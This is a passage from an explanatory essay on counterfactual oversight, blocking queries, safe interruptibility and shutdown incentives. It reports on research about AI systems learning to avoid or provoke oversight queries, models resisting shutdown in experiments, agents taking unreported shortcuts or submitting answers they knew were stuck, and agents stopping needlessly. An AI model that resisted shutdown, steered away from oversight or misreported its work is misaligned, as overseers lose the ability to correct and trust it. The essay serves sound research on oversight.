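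*UniIntervene++* (2026), a later robotics project, gives more of the work to the imitator, a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot's training, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A human can still take over in an emergency.

### Doing something safe while the question waits

Saunders and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the human doesn't always have to be on duty. When an action seems likely to lead to an unfamiliar situation, the system can block it and send it to the human to judge later. Until then, the system needs a safe default action. A forklift, for example, can avoid the wet aisle and fetch other boxes.

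The default has to stay safe for the whole response time L. A car can hold its lane for a few seconds, but if the overseer takes an hour to answer, the car will reach a bend long before then. As with the stopped car, the snapshot should show the moment of decision, not the default.

Software agents often have other work to do while they wait for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human, such as a manager with a separate agent for each purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing information. A question stays pending until the manager answers or the agent finds the information and withdraws the question. The model assigns separate costs to delay, searching, notifying the manager and the manager's time in answering.

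Wang and colleagues find that an agent with more independent work may do better to ask sooner, since the manager may answer while the agent is still busy. They also show that ranking the questions one agent at a time can't always give the best order, because each answer delays all the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask. They assume the manager's answers and the successful searches are always correct.

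If a system under counterfactual oversight can cancel a random query once it thinks it knows the answer, the overseer sees only the cases that the system found hard. When the system was confident but mistaken, it would cancel the query that could have corrected it.

### When language-model agents stop to ask

Recent experiments test whether language models can pick good moments to involve a human. They concern help with the current task rather than random checks, but choosing when to make a blocking query takes the same skill.

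In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each worked with an AI agent on 20 web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget. The participants could pause the agent or take over at any step. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to deal with awkward web pages. They fell into four groups: those who rarely intervened, those who intervened often, those who made brief corrections and handed control back, and those who took over late and finished the task themselves.

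The researchers then had models predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. People did so on about 15% of the 251 test steps. The timing score is highest when a model predicts an intervention at exactly the right step, and falls with each earlier false alarm:

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Timing score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 0.151 |
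| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained for the task | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 85.3% | 0.303 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved open models by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but these models started out far worse than a policy of never asking. The best trained model only matched that policy's accuracy, and its timing score was barely above that of Claude without the training. The test data contain only about 37 interventions, so small differences between models mean little.

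They also built a trained model into a working agent, which then asked for help only when the model predicted the user would step in. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and participants weren't randomly assigned to a version, so part of the difference may come from who took part. The model also learns when people intervene, which isn't always when they should. The driver in the Uber crash, for example, took over too late.

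Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what an answer is worth at different moments. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. Four language models took part, in more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks using software tools (MCP-Atlas) and tasks repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro):

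| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, software tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, software tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that agents do worse with an answer after the halfway point than with no answer. Their figures show this for some of the software-tool tasks, but in code repair even an answer 90% of the way through was clearly better than none. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, timing made little difference, perhaps because the agents usually failed anyway.

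These results show how much an agent can lose by waiting for a safe stopping point before asking a question. In the software-tool tasks, an agent that waited until halfway through to ask about its goal would have gained 4 percentage points instead of 38. The loss applies only to the task in progress, since an answer that the system uses for training helps with later decisions no matter when it arrives.

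In a further 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so the model that asked more often succeeded less often. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in its 100 sessions, although every task had something missing.

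## Whether a system learns to avoid or invite queries

A model that controls when a human is queried also controls how often it is interrupted, and training can change how it uses that control. If a pause lowers the system's total score and its behaviour affects the chance of a pause, a learner that looks ahead has an incentive to act in ways that reduce queries. If the answers make its work easier, it has an incentive to invite more. The learner only has to find out which actions raise its total score for this to happen, even if it has no goal of escaping oversight.

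### A forklift that is either working or waiting

Suppose a forklift makes one decision a second and waits two hours for each answer, so a blocking query costs it L = 7,200 decisions. While it works, it earns r points per decision, and each decision leads to a query with probability q. While it waits, it earns nothing, but each answer may bring a benefit worth v points. For example, the overseer may send a worker to clear a blocked aisle. Each working decision then earns r + qv points on average and takes up 1 + qL seconds, so the long-run average score per second is

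(r + qv) / (1 + qL).

The table compares normal driving (r = 1, q = 0.001%) with some alternatives. The numbers are illustrative, and the example follows from the protocol, not from Christiano's posts.

| The alternative to normal driving | Average for normal driving | Average for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 0.95, with the same q because a coin sets it | 0.933 | 0.886 |
| Earns 0.95 and never leads to a query | 0.933 | 0.950 |
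| Earns 0.9 and doubles q, when each answer is worth 28,800 points | 1.201 | 1.290 |

In the second row, the forklift does better by working 5% more slowly to avoid an event that happens only once in 100,000 decisions. Otherwise, it would spend nearly 7% of its time waiting. In the third row, each answer is worth eight hours of normal work and takes only two, so the forklift gains by provoking queries.

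With r fixed, a higher q raises the average if v is greater than rL and lowers it if v is smaller. Waiting can be attractive even when the answer is worth nothing, if carrying on would lose points. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

A learner that scores each decision separately would compare 1 with 0.95 and drive normally, because the loss from waiting falls on later decisions. It could still learn to avoid queries if the overseer's ratings favoured that. An overseer tired of interruptions, for example, might give higher ratings to actions that cause fewer stops. In MONA, the overseer's forecasts could have the same effect.

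### Which designs give the system control

The forklift can't change q if an independent coin decides when to query, but it can change how many points a query loses by choosing where to be when one arrives. If a two-hour stop on the wet patch would ruin goods worth 20,000 points, each decision made there loses 0.2 points on average at q = 0.001%. A long-run learner would take a small detour to avoid that loss. The detour is sensible as long as queries block, but the forklift would be taking it because of the queries, even if the overseer would have told it to go straight across. The overseer would also see fewer decisions about wet floors, because the forklift would make fewer.

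Other ways of triggering queries also give the system control over q. If it asks only when its predictions disagree, it can reduce stops by keeping to familiar aisles. If it asks when the stakes are high, it has a reason to prefer small jobs.

A challenger creates incentives in both directions. In Christiano's concrete protocol, program A earns its +1 or −1 only when program B challenges. If B challenges a proposal with probability c and the overseer would approve of it with probability x, A's expected score is

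c × (2x − 1).

If A's training added up these scores, A would gain by attracting challenges it expected to win and avoiding others. Christiano's rule of training for a high score *given* a review and dividing each score by the probability of a review both remove c from the comparison, but neither removes the loss from waiting.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone less or more likely to press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The forklift behaves the same way and is indifferent only when v equals rL.

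One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad suggests that this needn't hold, and gives the example of a dog that would rather keep what it has in its mouth but drops it when asked. An approval-directed agent might similarly not interfere with queries if the overseer rated interference low. But the overseer would have to notice that the forklift was driving slowly to avoid questions.

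### Learning as if interruptions will never happen again

Orseau and Armstrong try to remove the effect of interruptions from what a system learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents their paper as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building systems that accept correction.

In Orseau and Armstrong's opening example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

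Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. For each history h of actions and observations, a function I(h) gives the chance that the situation calls for an interruption. A number θ_t limits how often interruptions really happen at step t, and a policy π_INT chooses the actions during one. If the agent's own policy is π, it takes action a with probability

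θ_t × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t × I(h)) × π(a | h).

The policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a sequence of θ_t rising to 1 for which

V(π*) − V(π) → 0.

Here π* is the best policy for an agent that nobody interrupts. Both values V measure future rewards without further interruptions, starting from the situations the interrupted agent has reached. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. An agent that people have interrupted many times should eventually act as well as if they would never interrupt it again.

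A two-state example shows how an agent can fail this test. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. In state s1, action a earns 1 and leads to s2, while action b earns 0.9 and stays in s1. In s2, action a earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in s2, choosing a is worth at most 1.75. An agent that plans for interruptions therefore stays in s1 forever and gives up the policy that would be better without them.

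Whether a learner falls into this trap depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. After taking action a in state s, earning r and arriving in a new state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount, 0.5 in the example, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. It uses the best next action even if an interruption forces a different one. In s2, the uninterrupted values are 2 for a and 1 for b, so Q-learning always moves its estimate for entering s2 towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

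Sarsa, another standard method, updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. When an interruption forces b, Sarsa moves the estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With interruptions half the time, these targets average 1.75, and later updates push the estimates lower still. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid s2. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe-Sarsa, ignores the forced action and draws the next action for the update from the agent's own policy. Its estimates converge to the same values however often people interrupt the agent.

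The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so θ_t can't rise too quickly. Orseau and Armstrong also construct an idealised agent that is safely interruptible, in the weaker sense, in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily have the same property. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several agents learning together, such as a fleet of forklifts.

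### Why a query is different from an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions override the agent's actions, while a blocking query makes the agent wait for an answer. They don't discuss queries, but their method suggests how engineers should record them. If the training data show a forced action called "wait", the lost time counts against waiting, and Q-learning gives the agent no reason to drive slowly. If the data instead show "drive normally" followed by a two-hour gap and ruined goods, the loss counts against driving normally, and the agent will learn to avoid queries even with Q-learning. Deleting the interrupted stretches from the data may not help, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias.

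Safe interruptibility requires that the agent learn the same policy with or without interruptions. But a query is supposed to change the policy through the overseer's answer. The system should therefore learn from the answer but not from what it loses by waiting for it.

Ignoring future pauses also has a drawback, because a forklift that learns as if no query will ever come has no reason to put its boxes down in case one does. Orseau and Armstrong leave a similar problem for future work. If people interrupt an agent at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to accept the interruption and also prepare its current tasks for it.

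### When an agent follows an instruction to stop

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give conditions under which an agent neither ignores an instruction to stop nor avoids one by misleading the human. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never tells it to stop, or open a new window after being told to stop.

Let H = 0 mean that the human asks for a shutdown, S = 0 that the agent and any helpers it has created shut down, and U the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt require three things:

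- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the instruction is imposed from outside, so the agent must obey even when this human would not normally have given it.
- **Vigilance:** The human asks for a shutdown whenever the information they have implies that stopping is better than continuing.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. The agent doesn't arrange things so that shutting it down would leave the human below the neutral level on average.

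Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent's expected utility to the human is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human tells the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The conditions still allow some manipulation. For instance, an agent could cure cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power.

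Caution matters for blocking queries because stopping at the wrong moment may do serious harm, as when a car stops while overtaking, however obedient the system is. Carey and Everitt make the same point about a system that runs an electricity network. They say that shutdown should ideally mean handing back control responsibly, which for a car would mean reaching a safe stopping point first.

Most decisions under counterfactual oversight involve no real instruction. The closest idea to this in their paper is *shutdown alignment*, in which an agent shuts down whenever it needs to, whether or not anyone tells it to. Such an agent can work out what the human values and still disobey a direct order. If the human's values then change, the agent may obstruct the human. So a forklift that predicts "stop" correctly today must still obey when a real overseer says it.

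Carey and Everitt also compare ways of removing the incentive to influence instructions. *Utility indifference* pays the agent a compensating reward when a shutdown instruction arrives. The agent then plans as if none will come, so it may fail to prepare for one. *Causal indifference* has the agent maximise

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is its score for normal work and R_S its score for shutting down properly. The agent prepares for both cases, but its plan can't gain anything by making one of them more likely. For queries, an independent coin achieves much the same thing physically, because the chance of a query stays fixed whatever the system does.

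Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed, so vigilance may fail. Carey and Everitt's algorithm imposes all three conditions directly, but it requires knowledge of the human's utility function. They acknowledge that a system with that knowledge would need instructions much less.

### Evidence from trained language models

Recent experiments measure whether language models ask for help, confirm their actions or accept shutdown. None of the experiments described here trains a model under random blocking queries, so the evidence for steering is indirect.

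The clearest sign that training can discourage check-ins comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter customer-service agent on shopping tasks with simulated customers. The reward depended only on whether the final database was correct, so asking for confirmation earned nothing in itself. In tests, they replaced some of the customers' words with "[inaudible]". When this hid a customer's "yes", the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with customers it could always hear, it went ahead 78% of the time. Going ahead did no harm here because the hidden answer was "yes", but the same habit would be dangerous if the answer were "no".

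Bao and colleagues used a policy-search method, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are safely interruptible. The model may simply have learned that confirmation made no difference to its score, which would explain the result without its having planned ahead to avoid questions. In a separate experiment on booking tasks, Bao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for attempts to recover missing information. The model made such attempts no more often than before, apparently because runs of the same task too rarely differed in the bonus they earned.

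A denser reward worked better in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Each useful question earned 0.3, each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and a final reward depended on the share of gaps the model had asked about. The model then asked about more of the gaps and wasted fewer questions, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. Counting only the reward per question, asking increases the expected reward if the chance of a useful answer is above 25%. That threshold doesn't depend on how long the human needs to answer, so this reward wouldn't teach a forklift when it has time to wait.

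Trinh and colleagues also tested larger models without this training, on 300 tasks with three to five gaps each:

| Model | Gaps asked about, databases | Useful questions, databases | Gaps asked about, programming | Useful questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
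| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The models missed many gaps and wasted many questions, so making them ask more often would not be enough. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents stopped too late, for instance cancelling a flight before finding that they couldn't book the replacement.

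Newer models are much more careful, at least in some cases. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a name that matches two records. When the search displayed one record but reported two matches, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs on average. When it displayed both records, they did so in 20%. Most of these agents could report the number of matches when asked, so many acted despite having the information. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never went ahead in either case.

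The same models also stopped when only one record existed. If a note said that other records might match, they acted in fewer than 15% of runs, whether there was one record or two. Zhao and colleagues consider stopping correct here because the agent had no way to check, but the user still has to answer a question that a better search tool would have made unnecessary.

In everyday use, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users questions fairly often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but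 cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and the data don't show how many.

Experiments on shutdown come closer to testing resistance. Thorstad reviews work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With the strongest instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply removed the resistance in the three models they tested.

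Thorstad concludes that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task, and that these results are weak evidence about shutdown in a catastrophe. That reading is plausible, but it is only limited reassurance about blocking queries, since waiting for an answer also keeps a model from finishing its task.

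## What an overseer can judge when asked without warning

Even if a system can't influence when it queries the overseer, the overseer has to judge whichever decision the coin picks. Suppose a forklift has followed predicted advice and gone round the same wet patch 99 times today, and its 100th decision leads to a query. An overseer who sees one wet patch will probably say "go round". A supervisor who had already given that answer 99 times would by now have said "find out where the water is coming from". Staying in practice wouldn't help the overseer, because they don't know the floor's history.

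### Replacing a consulted human with a predicted one

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, argued about this kind of substitution in December 2015, in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. The page is about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a genie, an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people. A genie can question its user before and during a task. Yudkowsky thought a genie was plausibly much easier to build safely than a system that decides for itself what is good in the long term. Christiano thought a genie would be at a big disadvantage because it needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision. If those humans rely on other AI systems that need humans in turn, the effort can grow exponentially.

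Christiano proposed turning the genie into a "pseudo-genie", which uses counterfactual oversight wherever the genie would consult a person or give them a chance to intervene. His weak claim, a version of his division of failures, is that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically. His strong claim replaces "inaccurate" with "obviously and badly wrong", and assumes that the human behaves sensibly. The strong claim matters more in practice, since no predictor is always accurate. Christiano set aside the problem that the system might believe it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human, and predict accordingly.

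He was confident because of the kind of mistakes he expected. A pseudo-genie needs only a crude picture of its user to know that the user won't give an order that predictably kills them. In the Arbital post on act-based agents, his name for systems that follow their users' short-term preferences, he says the right behaviour is surrounded by a very wide range of behaviours that are good enough. Ryan Carey, later a co-author of *Human Control*, replied that this seems true of actions from the range of things people do, but that a system that searches for the best-scoring action could still find a catastrophic one.

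In a reply of 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, the human might answer differently because they haven't seen the last 99 questions, which the system answered by simulation. The two people in the warehouse differ in this way. Yudkowsky also doubted that the genies worth building could predict people reliably at the most critical moments.

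The unseen questions are a serious problem for training. At p = 0.001%, a run of 100 rounds contains a query about once in 1,000 runs, and two queries about once in two million. The system therefore almost never gets a real answer from someone who has already answered a question in the same run. It could become perfectly accurate about a person who is new to the case and still be wrong about the person a genie would have consulted throughout. The weak claim holds if "inaccurate" means inaccurate about the person consulted throughout, but the queries test only predictions about the person who is new to the case.

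Yudkowsky's main objection to the strong claim uses an example with ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts that the human will say "red" again. The human finds this absurd, although it was a reasonable guess from the AI's data. "Obviously and badly wrong" must therefore mean wrong to the human, and the system may have no way to tell when it is about to make such a mistake. Yudkowsky would keep real humans involved because the AI's predictions might differ from their judgments in a critical new case.

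### A remark that never appears in the predictions

Yudkowsky worried more about small errors that add up. Suppose a human would say a particular important thing in at least one of every 100 rounds, and its absence from all 100 would be catastrophic. In any single round, the human most likely won't say it, so a system that always acts on the most likely answer will omit it all 100 times.

If the chance is 1% in every round, independently of the others, the chance that the human makes the remark at least once is

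1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Predicting the whole run at once doesn't help if the system still picks the most likely outcome, which is complete silence. Complete silence has a probability of 37%, compared with about 0.4% for any particular run with one remark.

On this reading, a real human would also stay silent for the whole run 37% of the time, so the genie would often fail too. Yudkowsky seems to have in mind someone who reliably speaks up eventually. Suppose they speak exactly once and are equally likely to do so in any of the 100 rounds. If they have said nothing before round k, the chance that they speak in round k is 1/(101 − k). That is 1% in the first round, 2% in round 51, 50% in round 99 and 100% in the last.

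Two changes might help. The system could draw its answer at random, using the predicted probabilities, and it could take account of the rounds so far. The table gives the chance that the remark appears at least once in 100 rounds:

| Source of the answers | Human speaks with a 1% chance each round | Human speaks exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| Real human in every round | 63% | 100% |
| Likeliest answer, ignoring earlier rounds | 0% | 0% |
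| Likeliest answer, given earlier rounds | 0% | 100%, but only at the end |
| Random draw, ignoring earlier rounds | 63% | 63% |
| Random draw, given earlier rounds | 63% | 100% |

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the remark is overdue by the 100th round, so leaving it out is a big prediction error. That reply is right for a predictor that has learned how a person's answers depend on what came before. But the predictor would have to learn this from real answers, and the people who give them have hardly ever taken part in the earlier rounds. The overseer would have to read the predicted exchanges, then answer as if the earlier answers were their own.

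Yudkowsky also considers a version with a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds and no final round. If a human had a 1% chance of making the remark in each round, they would make it about 10,000 times, but a system that acts on the most likely answer would never make it. The ten or so real answers from random queries would have only a 10% chance of including the remark.

Random draws have a drawback too, because they copy people's rare mistakes. If an overseer misreads one question in 1,000, a system that draws at random will reproduce about 100 misreadings in 100,000 decisions. A system that takes the likeliest answer will usually avoid them.

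Christiano's last reply in the thread doesn't address the example. He says he cares about the pseudo-genie because it would give a fairly clear research path from a safe genie to one that needs little human involvement. An earlier comment of his on the same Arbital page gives part of an answer. He thinks a classifier could learn to recognise "instructions that the human would object vigorously to with 1% probability", and that it would catch most of the instructions a human would in fact object to, as long as nothing is optimising plans to get past it.

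Such a system would react to even a 1% chance of an objection. But in the 100-round example, every round carries that chance, so the classifier would flag all of them. If each flag led to a blocking query, the human would again be involved in every decision. The method works better when the risk is concentrated. If the remark had a 10% chance in each of ten recognisable rounds and none in the other 90, the classifier would flag only those ten.

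Approval-directed agents can also take rare objections into account, because they act on the average predicted rating. If an action has a 99% chance of being rated 1 and a 1% chance of being rated −200, its average is −1.01, and the agent avoids it. With Christiano's payoffs of +1 and −1, the average would be 0.98, and the objection would make almost no difference.

### Rebuilding the history of a case

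An overseer can recover some of the missing history by reading and asking around. In Kumar's profile, Christiano gives the example of a phone that announces a calendar event during a call and can't determine whether it should have. It sends a transcript to an evaluator at Google, who studies it and asks the phone's owner how he felt about the announcement. The owner's answer gives the evaluator information that isn't in the transcript, but asking him interrupts a second person.

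*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the common ground that a user and an agent need, which is a shared understanding of the user's goals and of how the agent intends to reach them. People start building this understanding when they are first introduced to the agent and continue as they use it. An overseer who has never dealt with a particular machine has to build this understanding while answering the query.

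The records can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites a study in which five cooperating AI agents had to name the two cities, among the birthplaces of US presidents, that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Checking their work would take about half an hour of reading.

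Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An overseer whose snapshot contained only the result would probably have approved it.

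A well-chosen check can save a newcomer a lot of reading. For another task, the laboratory's lead researcher plots the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can still look right when every label is attached to the wrong frame, which can happen if an agent overlooks that one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how such mistakes escape notice, but not how common they are.

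They conclude that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. A blocking query pauses the agent, but the overseer still has to work out what happened.

### What it costs to interrupt a person

The waiting cost C(s, L) covers what happens to the machine and its surroundings. A query also takes a person away from something else. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, work at Microsoft Research from 2003, define an expected cost of interruption:

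ECI = Σ p(A | E) × u(D, A).

Here A is a state of attention, such as driving or giving a presentation, and the sum runs over all such states. E is the evidence about which state the person is in, which the system gathers from their computer use, calendar, microphone and camera. The cost u(D, A) is how many dollars the person would pay to avoid interruption D in state A. For example, someone might pay $10 to avoid a call during a meeting and $1 otherwise. If there is a 30% chance they are in a meeting, the expected cost of calling is $3.70.

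In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) used a more objective measure, resumption lag, which is the time people need to get back to a task after an interruption. They interrupted people at different boundaries within a task and tested how well the task's structure predicted the lag.

One way to reduce the disruption is bounded deferral, in which the system holds a message until the person is free or a maximum time has passed. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, examined three days of logs from 113 colleagues and found 4,803 busy spells, lasting 43 seconds on average. They also calculated how deferral would have affected two people's email over a working week. Holding each message for up to four minutes would have cut the alerts that arrived at busy moments from 20 to 4 for one person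 and from 80 to none for the other. These figures were calculated from logs and were not measured on people whose email was actually delayed.

A message that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long busy spell than a short one. With a standard deviation of 51.79 seconds, the average wait for the spell to end is

(43.12² + 51.79²) / (2 × 43.12) ≈ 53 seconds,

which is longer than the average spell. It is still very little next to an overseer's hour of thought.

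Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long to hold a message. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, λ the rate at which busy spells end, and f(t) the loss from a delay of t. If λ is constant, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

f′(t) < λc.

The left side is the cost of another second of delay, and the right side is the interruption cost that second is expected to save. With an average spell of 43 seconds and c = $2, λc is about 4.6 cents a second, or $167 an hour. A blocking query that idles a $50-an-hour forklift should therefore wait until the overseer is free, while one that stops a $1,000-an-hour production line should interrupt at once.

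If each second of delay does the same harm, the best policy is always one of these two. A maximum wait makes sense only when later seconds do more harm, for example when the forklift is carrying frozen food.

### One overseer and many machines

In counterfactual oversight, a question can wait until the overseer is free without biasing the sample, because a coin flip has already determined which decision to ask about. This works as long as the overseer eventually answers from a record of the original moment.

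Choosing *whether* to ask according to how busy someone is would bias the results. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) compared four ways of asking office workers whether they were interruptible. One program asked at random, four times an hour by default. Another asked whenever its prediction was uncertain. The other two weighed the value of an answer against the cost of the disturbance, set at $2 for a busy person and $1 for anyone else. Other things being equal, these two would ask less often at busy moments, just as a cautious forklift asks less often in hazardous places.

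The email studies assume that people are busy for reasons unrelated to the messages. With many machines, the queries keep the overseer busy. A warehouse with a thousand forklifts produces about three queries a day, as calculated earlier. At two hours each, they fill six hours of an eight-hour day. If they arrive at random during working hours, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of three hours before the overseer starts, so L is five hours instead of two.

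The fleet of a thousand cars, each making ten decisions a second, produces a query every ten seconds. If each query takes an hour to answer, 360 people must be answering queries at any moment. Better timing would not reduce that workload, so the designer would have to lower p, accept quicker answers or hire more overseers.

An overseer also needs a longer natural break than someone reading email. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that only about a quarter of email notifications made people switch to their email at once, and that people mostly used notifications to stay aware of what had arrived. An overseer has to answer the query, and a free minute is enough to glance at a message but not to reconstruct what a forklift has been doing all day. The best time to ask is therefore probably just after the overseer has finished the previous case.

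### How people answer agents' requests

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

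Asking rarely should therefore avoid much of the fatigue, but even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. A real overseer should do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and weren't asked to think carefully for an hour.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge because they show the goal and the steps together, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one. If the extra context explains the higher rejection rate, overseers may give better answers about whole plans than about single steps.

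Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports related figures from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), fits this explanation. Unlike an overseer who receives a random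 query, these users chose when to intervene and knew what the session was for.

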